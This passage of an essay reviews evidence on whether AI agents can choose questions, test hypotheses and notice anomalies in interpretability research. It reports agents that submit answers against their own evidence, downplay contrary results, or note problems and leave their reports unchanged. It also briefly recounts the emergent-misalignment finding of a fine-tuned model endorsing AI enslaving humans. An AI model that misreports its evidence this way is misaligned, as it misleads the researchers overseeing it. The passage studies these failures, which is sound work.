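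Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on these pairs hardly depended on which method was newer. This matters because a model could do well by spotting the newer method. Both methods came from the same paper, and authors usually compare their own new method with older ones and seldom publish a new method that lost. The system also scored 63.6% on ideas from an unpublished set of 35 projects, which it can't have seen before.

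Even a small model can learn to predict which of two research ideas will do better. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, leaving out pairs with close results. Its accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without this training.

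Newer general-purpose models have some of this ability without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), five frontier models were better at predicting whether a change would help or hurt than at predicting which changes would have a large effect. This weakness matters when choosing what to study, because the few ideas with large effects are the most worth finding.

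The practical benefit so far is modest. In *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026), a model chose which of a research agent's candidate solutions to run. This raised the agent's average score on a set of machine-learning tasks from 0.684 to 0.711, or to 0.729 when the model could also run small pilot experiments before choosing.

All of these problems are outcome-gradable, meaning that a measured result can rank the solutions without expert judgement. Many interpretability questions can't be graded this way. Wen and colleagues filtered out papers whose aim was "understanding", which would probably have excluded much of interpretability research.

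Researchers could train a similar predictor for narrower questions in interpretability, such as which of two methods will find features that steer a model more reliably. This could be useful for pragmatic interpretability, where methods are scored on a stated task. But no one has collected thousands of past questions about what to understand in a model and recorded whether each was worth asking. Until someone does, a predictor can't learn to choose such questions in the same way.

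### What better judgement is worth

Suppose a director has ten candidate questions and time for one. Suppose also that the questions' true values and a judge's scores both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with a correlation of r. If r is 0 the scores are useless, and if it is 1 they are perfect. The judge then ranks a random pair of questions correctly with probability

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

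If both quantities are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the judge's two scores is r times the difference in true value, plus √(1 − r²) times independent noise. On a plot with the difference in value on one axis and the noise on the other, the possible pairs are spread evenly in every direction around the centre. The judge is wrong about the pairs in two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arccos(r). Together these wedges make up arccos(r)/π of the circle, so the judge is right about the remaining 1 − arccos(r)/π, which is the formula.

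Solving the formula for r gives r = sin(π(P − 1/2)). The best of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a judge who picks the highest-scoring of ten questions gains an average of r × 1.54 standard deviations.

| Judge | Pairs ranked correctly | r | Average gain from choosing one of ten, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 0 | 0 |
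| Fable 5's score on TASTE | 60% | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Researchers' estimated score on TASTE | 77% | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| Perfect judge | 100% | 1 | 1.54 |

If the questions were worth 100 points on average, with a standard deviation of 30, a random choice would yield an average of 100 points, the 60% judge about 114 and the 77% judge about 135. Anthropic calls the step that produces this difference a "single-digit fraction" of the work.

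Generating more ideas doesn't make up for a weaker judge very well. The 60% judge would need roughly 6,000 candidates to do as well as the 77% judge does with ten, though a pipeline that could pursue many different questions would depend less on picking the right one.

These numbers only illustrate TASTE, because the formula assumes random pairs and Baig and colleagues chose pairs with a clear gap between the scores. Such pairs are easier to rank, so r would probably be lower on ordinary pairs for both people and models. The researchers' agreement before discussion and filtering was 53%, which corresponds to an r of about 0.09 and a gain of 0.14 standard deviations. However, the proposals had already been heavily filtered, and a director should find it easier to choose among options that range from hopeless to excellent. The models' scores are also imprecise. Fable 5's could plausibly be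 anywhere from 50% to 70%, which corresponds to a gain of 0 to 0.9 standard deviations.

The labels on TASTE are also preferences, so r measures how well a judge predicts another researcher's opinion. This can understate or overstate how well the judge predicts true value. If two experts make independent mistakes, a correlation of 0.75 between them implies that each has a correlation of about 0.87 with the truth. But if they share a mistaken view, they can agree closely and both be wrong. If interpretability researchers had ranked proposals a few years ago, they would probably have favored those that used sparse autoencoders, and a model that predicted this would have scored highly whether or not the enthusiasm was justified.

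To separate good judgement from shared opinion, researchers have to pursue some of the rejected questions too and compare the results, as Kanke did with small experiments. This would be expensive for questions that take months to answer, even if agents did most of the work, and somebody would still have to judge which answers mattered.

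## Once the question is fixed, can agents form and test good hypotheses?

Agents can do much of this work, especially when their ideas can be scored quickly. The best agents form sensible hypotheses about a model's features and write good controls. On some machine-learning problems, at least one model now uses computing power more efficiently than human experts do. Agents are less reliable at interpreting results, and some ran the right experiment on a feature but then ignored the result.

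### One loop, step by step

The quickest way to explain a feature is to show a language model the texts that activate it most strongly and ask what they have in common. The answers are often too broad, because the model never tests them on texts that could prove them wrong. Agent loops add these tests. Two forerunners were FIND (2023) and MAIA (2024). FIND is a benchmark on which language models work out what an unknown function does by trying inputs. MAIA is an agent that makes and edits images to find out what neurons in vision models respond to.

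Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a loop of this kind for language models. One agent looks for candidate features, and another explains them in these steps:

1. The agent collects one or more starting explanations, for example from the user or from the texts that activate the feature most.
2. For each explanation, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature if the explanation is right, and 12 similar texts that should not.
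3. It runs the texts through the model and records how strongly the feature responds to each.
4. It scores every explanation on seven measures and ranks the explanations by their average place. Two measures are statistical, such as the difference between the average responses to the two sets of texts, divided by their spread. For most of the others, a language model judges the fit, for instance by guessing from the explanation alone which texts activated the feature.
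5. It looks at the measures on which an explanation did worst and writes new ones. If the guesses were poor, the explanation is probably too broad.
6. It stops when the same explanation stays on top and new controls turn up no more exceptions, or when it runs out of rounds.

The first explanation of one feature described it as expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. All four revisions added that the text was in informal French. The best revision had an average rank of 1.92 out of five, and the original had 4.07.

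For another feature, the loop never settled on one description. "Coding snippets and equations" and one about medical research terms scored almost equally well, so the agent reported that the feature seemed to have more than one meaning. The agents in the Portuguese task did not have the option of reporting more than one meaning.

How often revision helps is harder to judge, because up to four revised explanations competed against one original. If all five were equally good and the ranking was random, a revision would come first 80% of the time. A revision came first for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini ran the loop, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. With GPT-4o mini, the original won more often than the revision from any single round.

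That comparison may be too harsh, since the revisions tend to resemble each other and so aren't four independent chances. A fairer test would have compared the original with only the last revision, on measures that had not guided the revising. In the French example a loop fixed a bad explanation, but the win rates don't show that this usually happens.

### Twenty searches through a dictionary

The agents in SAEScientist-Bench had the opposite job of starting with a concept and finding its feature. The 20 tasks cover 17 concepts, including six languages, cats, tax filing, weather forecasts and reports of clinical symptoms. Three concepts appear twice, once for each of two layers of Gemma-2-9B-IT. Each of the ten agents tried every task three times, choosing from 131,072 features each time, and the evaluator scored their choices on texts and prompts that the agents had not seen.

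Tan and colleagues used three scores. The first is for prominence:

prominence = 100 × 2r₀ / (r + r₀)

The evaluator computes r by sorting the whole dictionary by how strongly each feature responds to texts on the concept, then taking the submitted feature's average rank. The reference feature's average rank is r₀. A submitted feature that ties with the reference gets 100 points. Scores drop quickly near the top of the ranking. If the reference feature averages 13th place, a feature that averages 39th gets only 50 points, although it ranks above more than 99.9% of the dictionary.

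The second score is for selectivity:

selectivity = 100 × max(0, 2A − 1)

Here A is the probability that the feature responds more strongly to a random text on the concept than to a random control, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0 and perfect separation scores 100.

The third is for steering:

steering = 100 × max(0, (T − max(T₀, Tᵣ)) / 4)

GPT-4o rated how much of the concept appeared in the model's output, from 0 to 4. T is the average rating with steering, T₀ is the rating without it, and Tᵣ is the rating after the evaluator added a random direction of the same length. Subtracting the larger of T₀ and Tᵣ from T removes credit for content that would have appeared without steering or that any disturbance would have caused.

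The overall score is the plain average of the three.

| | Prominence | Selectivity | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference features | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 | 85.56 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 | 65.82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 | 65.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 | 65.04 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 | 62.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (lowest) | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 | 50.27 |

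The top three agents are too close to rank, since Kimi K3's overall score varied by about two points between runs. Kimi K3 scored about 20 points below the reference features. It lost roughly nine of those points on steering, nine on prominence and two on selectivity.

Tan and colleagues took the cat feature from a public collection and chose most of the others with a procedure that relied on the same texts later used to grade the agents. The reference score of 85.56 therefore doesn't show how well a human expert would do on the same task. A person with the agents' tools and an hour per concept might score well below it, but nobody seems to have tested this.

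### Sound controls and wrong readings

The agents often came across the reference feature but chose something else. Claude Opus 5 submitted the reference feature in 25 of 60 attempts, but in another 27 it measured that feature directly and preferred a different one. Sonnet 5 submitted the reference feature in 24 attempts. In another 21, the feature appeared in its search results, but Sonnet never tested it.

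More searching didn't reliably help. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran about 13 rounds of candidate tests per task and came sixth, while Kimi K3 ran about three and came first.

Opus 5 tested its hypotheses well when it searched for the cat feature. One candidate responded strongly (32.92) to a sentence about a cat asleep on a windowsill. Opus 5 then tried text containing "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter", and the candidate responded to those as well (44.00 and 24.54) because it was detecting the letters "cat". Opus 5 rejected it and picked a feature that responded to the sentence about the cat (30.96) and hardly at all to the other two phrases.

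GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, designed equally good controls when looking for a feature that represents clinical symptoms. It wrote texts about hospital administration, drug chemistry and an angry customer, and used them to eliminate two candidates. It rejected a third because it responded to a patient's headache but not to a sore throat. It also wrote a medical history for a 55-year-old accountant with no symptoms. The feature it chose activated at 70.25 on that history, which suggests that the feature tracked the format of clinical notes. GLM-5.2 described this response as negligible and submitted the feature anyway. When the evaluator steered a model with the feature and asked it to introduce itself, the model produced a rambling patient history.

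Opus 5 made a cruder error of the same kind when it submitted the Portuguese feature against its own evidence. A simple rule could catch that error by rejecting any feature that responds more to a control than to the target text. GLM-5.2's mistake is harder to catch automatically, because somebody has to decide how much response to a control is too much.

In some cases, though, an agent had a good reason to reject the reference feature. Kimi K3 chose feature 41424 for Portuguese after it did not activate on an English text about Portugal's beaches and wine. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the feature on an English text about the Portuguese language and where people speak it, and it activated at 33.67, higher than on either Portuguese text in the same test (20.96 and 26.81). Claude Opus 4.8 found that it activated at 45.58 on a French passage about Brazil, compared with 10.02 on a Portuguese sentence.

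Feature 41424, the reference feature, therefore seems to respond to some texts about Portuguese or Brazil as well as to Portuguese itself. The evaluator's 12 controls didn't reveal this, so it received a perfect selectivity score. Sol submitted a feature that stayed at zero on the English text. That feature had drawbacks, including a weak response to Portuguese, but its prominence score was low partly because it was compared with a reference that hadn't been put through Sol's tougher test.

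### Choosing on activation and grading on steering

The agents did worst at steering, and Tan and colleagues conclude that agents find features that correlate with a concept much more easily than features that cause the model to express it. But the agents had no way to steer the model themselves. Their search tool returned only activations and places in the dictionary, so they had to choose a feature by what it responds to, even though the evaluator graded it partly on how it changed the output.

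What activates a feature often differs from what the feature makes the model say. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent that studies both. Of the features it could explain reliably for both input and output, 70.7% had different meanings for the two. They give the example of a feature that responds to words about cats but pushes the model towards words such as "cute" and "lovely". An agent that relied on activation alone would pick this feature to make the model talk about cats, and the attempt would probably fail.

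Agents do better when they can intervene on the model. Liu and colleagues' agent can amplify a feature, see which words become more or less likely, and revise its explanation for up to ten rounds. Its descriptions of what features do to the output scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for an earlier method that makes no revisions. Claude Code, with basic instructions and no budget limit, scored 54.8% on a smaller sample and used about 17 times as many tokens per feature.

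A language model did much of this grading. Two interpretability researchers checked 40 of the features to see whether the agent had correctly described how input and output were connected. Their verdicts agreed with the automatic ones on 95% and 92.5% of them.

Better tools could therefore probably close some of the steering gap in SAEScientist-Bench. On real estate listings, agents had already found two features that steered much better than the reference, scoring 90 and 94 against 39. But about a third of the steered outputs from one feature, and half from the other, broke down into repetition or nonsense. This doesn't lower the steering score, so an agent that could steer would also need to check whether the output was still usable.

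### When an agent matches a published explanation

Another way to test an agent is to give it something researchers have already explained and see whether it reaches the same explanation. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tried this with six published circuit analyses and found that a matching explanation is weak evidence of discovery.

An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 received the list of parts in each circuit and 20 example prompts, and had to work out what each part does. Most of the parts were attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. In each round, the agent proposed three to five hypotheses and chose experiments, such as activation patching or checking which earlier words a head draws on. GPT-5 then compared the agent's explanations with the published ones.

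The agent matched the published explanations fairly often, but so did the same model when it was given one fixed set of results and ran no experiments. The agent's 14 or so tool calls per component gave it no consistent advantage.

One possible reason is that the model was recalling what it already knew. One of the circuits, which works out which person in a sentence receives something, is well known. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 to describe this circuit without running anything, it listed the heads by number and gave the role of each. This would have been easy to miss during the experiments, because the model never mentioned that it recognised the task, mostly used its own wording, and still got some of the roles wrong.

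Even without remembering a circuit, the model could often guess the roles of its parts, because researchers have published only a few analyses of this kind and the roles they describe are plausible from the task alone. For one of the six circuits, the published analysis sorts the parts into just two groups, so a random guess would be right about half the time.

The published explanation can also be wrong or incomplete. One paper had described a head in a small model, Pythia-160M, as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently support this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this accurately would have lost marks for contradicting the published explanation.

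A match with the published description is weaker evidence of discovery the more often an agent would match it without discovering anything. Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that an agent that had worked out a head's role would match the description 80% of the time, while one that relied on memory or guesswork would match it 60% of the time. If both cases were equally likely beforehand, a match would raise the probability of discovery from 50% to only about 57%.

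Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent used its evidence at all by mixing shuffled data into the experimental results for the circuit Claude had memorised. Accuracy hardly changed until shuffled data made up more than 70% of the mixture, and then it dropped sharply. Shuffling would not have lowered accuracy if the agent had relied only on memory, so the agent was using the results. But the stable accuracy up to 70% could mean either that the agent detected the pattern despite the noise or that it relied on memory when the data became unclear.

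They also proposed a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. A researcher can compare swaps within groups to swaps between groups to check whether an agent has grouped the heads sensibly. On a scale from −1 to 1, the groupings by human researchers scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on five tasks, and random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. The human groupings beat the agent's average on all five tasks, though by a very small margin on two. The test only covers which heads belong together, so an agent could pass it and still describe the heads' job wrongly.

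SAEScientist-Bench is less exposed to these problems because its evaluator measures how the submitted feature behaves. An agent can score well with a feature that nobody has described. The result still depends on the quality of the reference feature and the controls, as the Portuguese task shows.

### Experiments with a clear score

The strongest evidence that models can direct experiments comes from outside interpretability. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. It measures how well the models' chosen experiments turn out, rather than comparing their choices with experts' preferences, as TASTE does.

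The tasks are secret so that models can't train on them, but Jaffe and Sherburn published one they didn't use. The researcher gets five billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and has to pick 500 million to train a small language model. The score is how well the trained model predicts good text in all nine languages. The researcher can try many things, such as filtering out menus and spam or repeating the scarce Zulu and Basque pages.

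In each run, the model under test acts as the researcher. It describes an experiment, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the numbers without interpreting them. Since every researcher has the same coder, differences in the final score should come mainly from which experiments the researcher chooses and what it concludes from them. A run can use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU and up to 120 hours in total.

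Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked with the same coder under the same limits and designed their experiments without AI help. The expert baseline was the best human attempt on each task, which is a higher standard than the average expert's performance.

Jaffe and Sherburn summarise each model's skill as a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needs / GPU hours the model needs, for the same score

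Two runs seldom end with the same score, so the multiplier is calculated at the final score of whichever run did worse. It is the time the expert took to reach that score divided by the time the model took. For example, if the expert reaches its final score after the full 40 hours, and the model reaches that score after 20 hours and then does better, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model instead ends its 40 hours at a score the expert reached after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. The overall multiplier is the geometric mean over runs and tasks, with an extra conversion step for models far from the human level.

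The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At 2.3, it would need about 17 hours to reach what the best expert reached in 40. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and the multipliers vary greatly between them. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 1.72 and GPT-6 Astra 1.60, but their intervals include 1, so they may be no better than the experts.

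Opus 5.5's advantage is mostly speed. Its final improvement over a simple starting solution was only 1.14 times the expert's. Opus 5.5 was also cheaper, averaging $282 per run compared with $9,123 for a human.

These are still impressive results, and they make it hard to claim that models can't do iterative research. Claude Fable 5 labelled 540 of the models' final submissions by how new their methods were. It put none in the top category, which required at least one component that did not exist in the literature, but none of the human experts' submissions in this setting reached that category either.

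The transcripts show a weakness in how Fable 5.1 interpreted results. In the strongest human runs, researchers first measured how much the score varied when nothing important had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it was less able to tell which improvements were real.

More thinking between experiments may help. Jaffe and Sherburn did not let Opus 5 idle until it had generated 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model began to write down numerical predictions before results arrived, along with conditions for abandoning an experiment. The change made it an estimated 1.38 times as efficient, but the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is also consistent with no effect or a harmful one. Written predictions would be useful in interpretability too, because it is harder to dismiss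 a response of 70.25 as negligible after predicting a response near zero.

### Why TasteVal doesn't settle the matter for interpretability

Scoring on TasteVal's tasks usually takes less than ten minutes, and the researcher sees a validation score that closely tracks the hidden test score. If a model draws the wrong conclusion from one experiment, the next score will often reveal the mistake. When Opus 5 misread its Portuguese controls, it got no feedback that revealed the mistake before it submitted its answer. Without such feedback, an agent depends much more on reading each result correctly, which is where the agents have been weakest.

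Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this problem by hiding the scoring rule, the scores and the validation data on four tasks. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts in the comparison had seen their scores and might have done worse without them.

Both models built their own tests to make up for the missing score. Opus 5 often looked for public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, and its scores on that data were often poor predictors of the hidden score. Interpretability researchers constantly have to build tests like these, and Opus 5, the newer model, seems better at it.

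A hidden score is still easier to work towards than no score. Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks always had a correct measure of progress, even when the model couldn't see it. Some interpretability problems have one too. For example, an evaluator can rank candidates for the feature that best makes a model write Portuguese, and TasteVal is decent evidence that a strong model would search for it efficiently. But nobody can specify in advance a score that rises as a researcher gets closer to explaining why removing English features barely affects a model.

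TasteVal also gives the model a problem that stays the same for the whole run. A model can earn a high multiplier without choosing a question or showing that it would backtrack when an open-ended investigation fails.

The multiplier also measures savings in GPU time, which matter much more to a company that trains large models than to someone searching an existing dictionary of features. Each test in such a search takes little compute, and most of the work is interpreting the result.

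## Who notices the result that does not fit?

Often nobody notices a result that does not fit. Agents overlook many of these results, and when they do notice one, they frequently submit the expected answer anyway. A human director could catch some of them, but probably not from scores and summaries alone, because the odd measurement tends to be in the logs.

### Improbable results and interesting ones

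To notice an anomaly, a researcher needs an expectation, a result that departs from it, and some reason to think that the departure is neither a bug nor noise. The standard measure of the departure is surprise:

surprise = −log₂ p

Here p is the probability of the result under the current hypothesis, and surprise is measured in bits. A result with a probability of one half has 1 bit of surprise, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit.

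A very improbable result can still be uninteresting. Suppose the invented team looking for an English feature runs two experiments. In the first, it ranks ten unrelated control texts by how strongly a feature responds to them. Ten texts have 3,628,800 possible orders, so if all are equally likely, any order carries about 21.8 bits of surprise. In the second, the team removes the English features and the model predicts English as well as before. The team had given this a 2% chance, so it carries only about 5.6 bits. The order of the control texts is still the less interesting result, because any other order would have been just as improbable and no rival explanation predicts this one.

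A result is interesting when some other explanation would have made it much more likely, but that explanation is often a bug. The table gives three explanations for the unchanged English predictions, with invented probabilities.

| Explanation | Belief beforehand | Chance of this result | Belief after the result | After a check of the code | After a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English has its own features, and the result is a fluke | 90% | 2% | 17% | 60% | 5% |
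| The ablation code is broken | 8% | 95% | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| English is mixed up with general concepts | 2% | 60% | 11% | 40% | 95% |

The team should first suspect its code, so it runs the same code on the French features. If the model gets worse at French, the code works (in the table, this counts as conclusive). The team then repeats the English experiment on new sentences and gets the same result. Together, the two experiments raise the probability of the third explanation from 11% to 95%. An agent could run both quickly, but only if something prompts it to treat the result as a problem.

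### Two accidents

Grokking is a sudden improvement on new examples long after a network has memorised its training examples. Alethea Power, who led the team that found it, described the discovery at a conference in 2022, as Quanta Magazine (2024) reports. The team was training a network to add numbers modulo 97, which is like adding hours on a 97-hour clock. The network had memorised the sums in its training data and was getting worse on new ones. Then a team member went on holiday and forgot to stop the run, and the network eventually learned to do new sums too.

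A sensible pipeline would probably have stopped the run at that stage to save computing power, which would have prevented this discovery. Once the run had continued, the change in accuracy was so large that noticing it took no special skill.

Finding emergent misalignment took more curiosity. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained a model to write code with security holes. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), they asked the model to rate the security of its code from 1 to 100, and it gave a rating of 15. They then asked it to rate its own alignment, and it gave a 40. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, recalled thinking that "maybe it really is misaligned, and we should explore this". On prompts unrelated to code, the model's responses included malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans.

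The team found this by asking a question that the coding task didn't require, then taking the model's strange answer about itself seriously instead of dismissing it as nonsense. Scoring the model's code would not have revealed any of it.

These stories are a biased sample because people rarely talk about a forgotten training run that produced nothing. Finding out how scientists usually deal with unexpected results requires watching them work.

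### What working laboratories do

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent years recording the weekly meetings of molecular biology laboratories. *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, 2004), which Dunbar co-wrote, analysed 12 meetings at three laboratories. The scientists discussed 417 results, of which 223 (53%) were inconsistent with their predictions.

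The scientists at first blamed the method for 196 of the 223 unexpected results, suggesting for instance that the incubation temperature was wrong. They offered theoretical explanations for the other 27. But they followed up 154 of the unexpected results, and 84 of them occurred again. They then offered theoretical explanations for 51 of those 84 and still blamed the method for the other 33.

So unexpected results are common, and these scientists treated them as mistakes until they happened again. The invented team should do much the same. The scientists knew how often their methods failed, which made them slow to change a theory after one odd result. But the data only cover results that somebody brought to a meeting, so we can't tell how many anomalies people missed or kept to themselves.

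Scientists also reject anomalies that turn out to be real. In 1982, Dan Shechtman observed a crystal with five-fold symmetry, which the accepted theory ruled out, and other scientists were hostile to the finding for years before he won a Nobel Prize for it. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that a statistical model would probably have discarded the observation because it contradicted the training data. That may be right, but most experts at the time also discarded the observation.

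Dunbar told Times Higher Education that laboratories have developed "fairly sophisticated structures" for handling unexpected findings. The weekly meeting is presumably one of them, since people who did not run the experiment see its results there. A pipeline of short, separately scored tasks has no such structure unless somebody builds one.

### How a score discards an anomaly

In SAEScientist-Bench, an agent's score depends only on the feature it submits, so GPT-5.6 Sol received no credit for discovering the flaw in the benchmark's Portuguese feature. Investigating the flaw further would have used some of the agent's sixty minutes. A developer who repeatedly kept the highest-scoring agents would tend to select ones that don't investigate such flaws.

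Some scores penalise an agent for answering from its data. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave agents 18 questions about gene activity in cells, then secretly deleted or reversed the evidence for the correct answers. In one run, they removed PECAM1, the gene that identifies the cells lining blood vessels, from the data and asked which gene identifies those cells. The agent remarked that PECAM1 was missing but still chose it because it was "the only option left", and the benchmark gave it full marks.

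When the evidence was missing, agents running on Claude models said so in 35% of runs, but still gave the original answer in 84% of those runs. When the evidence contradicted the original answer, agents that followed it usually scored lower than agents that ignored it, because the answer key had not changed.

When the evidence was missing, Claude Code agents received less than half as much credit for the original answer if they were also offered "the provided data are insufficient" as an answer. Adding this option didn't lower their accuracy on the intact data. Researchers could add a similar option to the Portuguese task with almost no downside. It would not help when the evidence is reversed, because the data then do support an answer.

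Prior knowledge was part of the problem. The Claude agents followed reversed evidence in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Most of the runs that kept it never mentioned a conflict between the data and established biology, though such a conflict might also lead a biologist to distrust the data. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless labels on ten of the questions, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently analyse the data but often favoured their prior knowledge. The same problem could arise in interpretability research, where agents may remember published circuits.

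A narrow assignment can suppress a finding even without a score. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 short radiology cases that each mentioned a lung nodule and a more urgent problem, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Four models mentioned the urgent problem in nearly every case when asked for all significant findings, but in only 8% to 53% of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. These four were not the strongest models available, and one flagship model of the seven in the whole study reliably reported the urgent problem despite narrow instructions.

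People do this as well. In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Itai Yanai and Martin Lercher describe giving students invented data on the daily steps and body mass index of 1,786 people. A plot of steps against body mass index showed a picture of a gorilla. In *The data-hypothesis conversation*, they report that students who were only asked to analyse the data were almost five times as likely to see the gorilla as students who also had three hypotheses to test.

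Yanai and Lercher take this as a reason to explore data without a hypothesis. Felin, Koenderink and colleagues object in *Data bias* (2021) that data mean nothing until somebody approaches them with a question. They are right that a result is anomalous only relative to an expectation, but the students with no assigned hypothesis still had many expectations, including that a scatter plot doesn't look like a gorilla. So somebody without the narrow assignment should also look at the data.

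### Do agents report anomalies unprompted?

Nobody seems to have tested this for interpretability agents. Several studies in other fields come close, and most of them are discouraging.

*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) turned 30 neuroscience papers into a game in which agents choose studies and receive results, some of which are plausible fakes. After each result, the agent could ask to repeat the study, move on or draw a conclusion, and Cui counted a fake as caught if the agent asked for a repeat. When the models had to judge the validity of the fake results in isolation, many did about as well as chance. During the game, the share of fakes they caught could be even lower.

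Cui concludes that long tasks erode critical judgement. But the agents also rarely asked to repeat a genuine result, whereas someone guessing at random would have done so half the time. They may have had some ability to spot fakes but been too reluctant to ask for a repeat. The models date from 2025. The game also offered a repeat after every result, so it doesn't show what agents report when nobody offers one.

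Posit (2026), a company that makes data-analysis software, tested more directly whether models working on a dataset would notice oddities, such as one study site's cholesterol values having been filled in with estimates. The models mostly missed them. *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see* (Couch and Altman, 2025) had reported on a simpler test, in which models misread plots that contradicted their expectations. For one plot, Posit altered the data so that larger diamonds cost less, but every model described the usual positive relationship between size and price. Posit says newer models read counterintuitive plots much better, though still imperfectly.

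Agents sometimes miss even obvious anomalies. *Agon* (2026), which describes an automated research system, reports a robotics experiment in which the robot never touched its target in 1,280 attempts. The system recorded every attempt as normal.

In other cases, the agent notices the problem and continues anyway. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes an agent that had to identify a molecule. Its proposed structure should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured signal came from three. The agent noted the discrepancy and submitted the structure. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, also found agents accepting results despite evidence against them.

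The best counterexamples come from *Infinity Machine* (2026), a report on a self-improving research agent. Several agents in the project pointed out, without being asked, mistakes made by the people running it. One noticed that two benchmark files were identical, and others reported that a checking program crashed because somebody had left placeholders in it. These examples are encouraging but anecdotal, and a crashed program is much harder to overlook than a feature that responds slightly too strongly to a control text.

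### Making agents report more

The easiest remedy is to require a field in every report for anything unexpected. Zhang and Li already had their agents state whether the data supported their answer. When the evidence was reversed, agents that kept the original answer rarely claimed full support (13%), while agents that followed the evidence usually did (84%). For the agents that kept the original answer, the field recorded doubts that most of their analyses left out, so a director who read it would have learned much more than from the score alone.

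A stricter version makes the agent write down its expectations before each experiment. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a protocol in which agents record how strongly they believe a hypothesis and link every change of belief to a piece of evidence. Without the protocol, a planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on explicitly updating its beliefs. If the agent also had to give probabilities for possible results, software could calculate how surprising each result was and flag the very surprising ones, even when the agent dismissed them. But this only works for quantities that somebody thought to predict. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, those would have had to include the model's assessment of its own alignment.

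An agent can also admit a problem in one part of a report and ignore it in the conclusion. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) found that agents often correctly judged their own results to be broken and then left the report unchanged. The paper proposes that the system reject such a report until the agent changes the result or the claim. This seems worth doing, although agents might learn to get their reports accepted by criticizing their own results less harshly.

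Another remedy is to have a second agent read the logs without the original assignment. In a trial with 24 scenarios, Shin found that an independent critic with open-ended instructions recovered every finding that the narrowly instructed models had omitted. However, those findings were stated in a short text, and research logs are long. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tested auditing agents on research reports with altered claims. One report gave an error rate as 34% instead of 43%, and only five of nine auditors caught the change, because the correct number was buried in the output of a notebook. The auditors at least had a claim to compare with the logs, which an agent looking for anything strange would not have.

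Finally, the agents can send anomalies to a human director. Suppose a pipeline completes 10,000 runs in which nothing unusual happens, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of them. The director receives 500 false reports. If another 20 runs contain a real anomaly and the detector catches 16, about one report in 32 describes a real anomaly. At 20 minutes per report, reading them all would take 172 hours, or more than four working weeks.

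Agents could shorten this list by repeating each flagged experiment before reporting it. If the false alarms were pure chance, 25 of the 500 (5%) would recur. If real anomalies recurred 80% of the time, about 13 of the 16 would remain, so the director would have 38 reports, a third of them real. This estimate is optimistic because bugs recur too. In the laboratories that Dunbar studied, scientists still blamed the method for 39% of the unexpected results that recurred. If half of the false alarms recurred, 250 would remain. Many of those might share a cause, such as one broken script, and an agent could group them into a single report.

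Current agents may be far from raising too many false alarms. The agents in Cui's study hardly ever questioned a genuine result, and most of the other studies also found agents that said too little. For now, it is probably safe for a director to make them much more suspicious.

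## Can agents revise a framework after their hypotheses fail?

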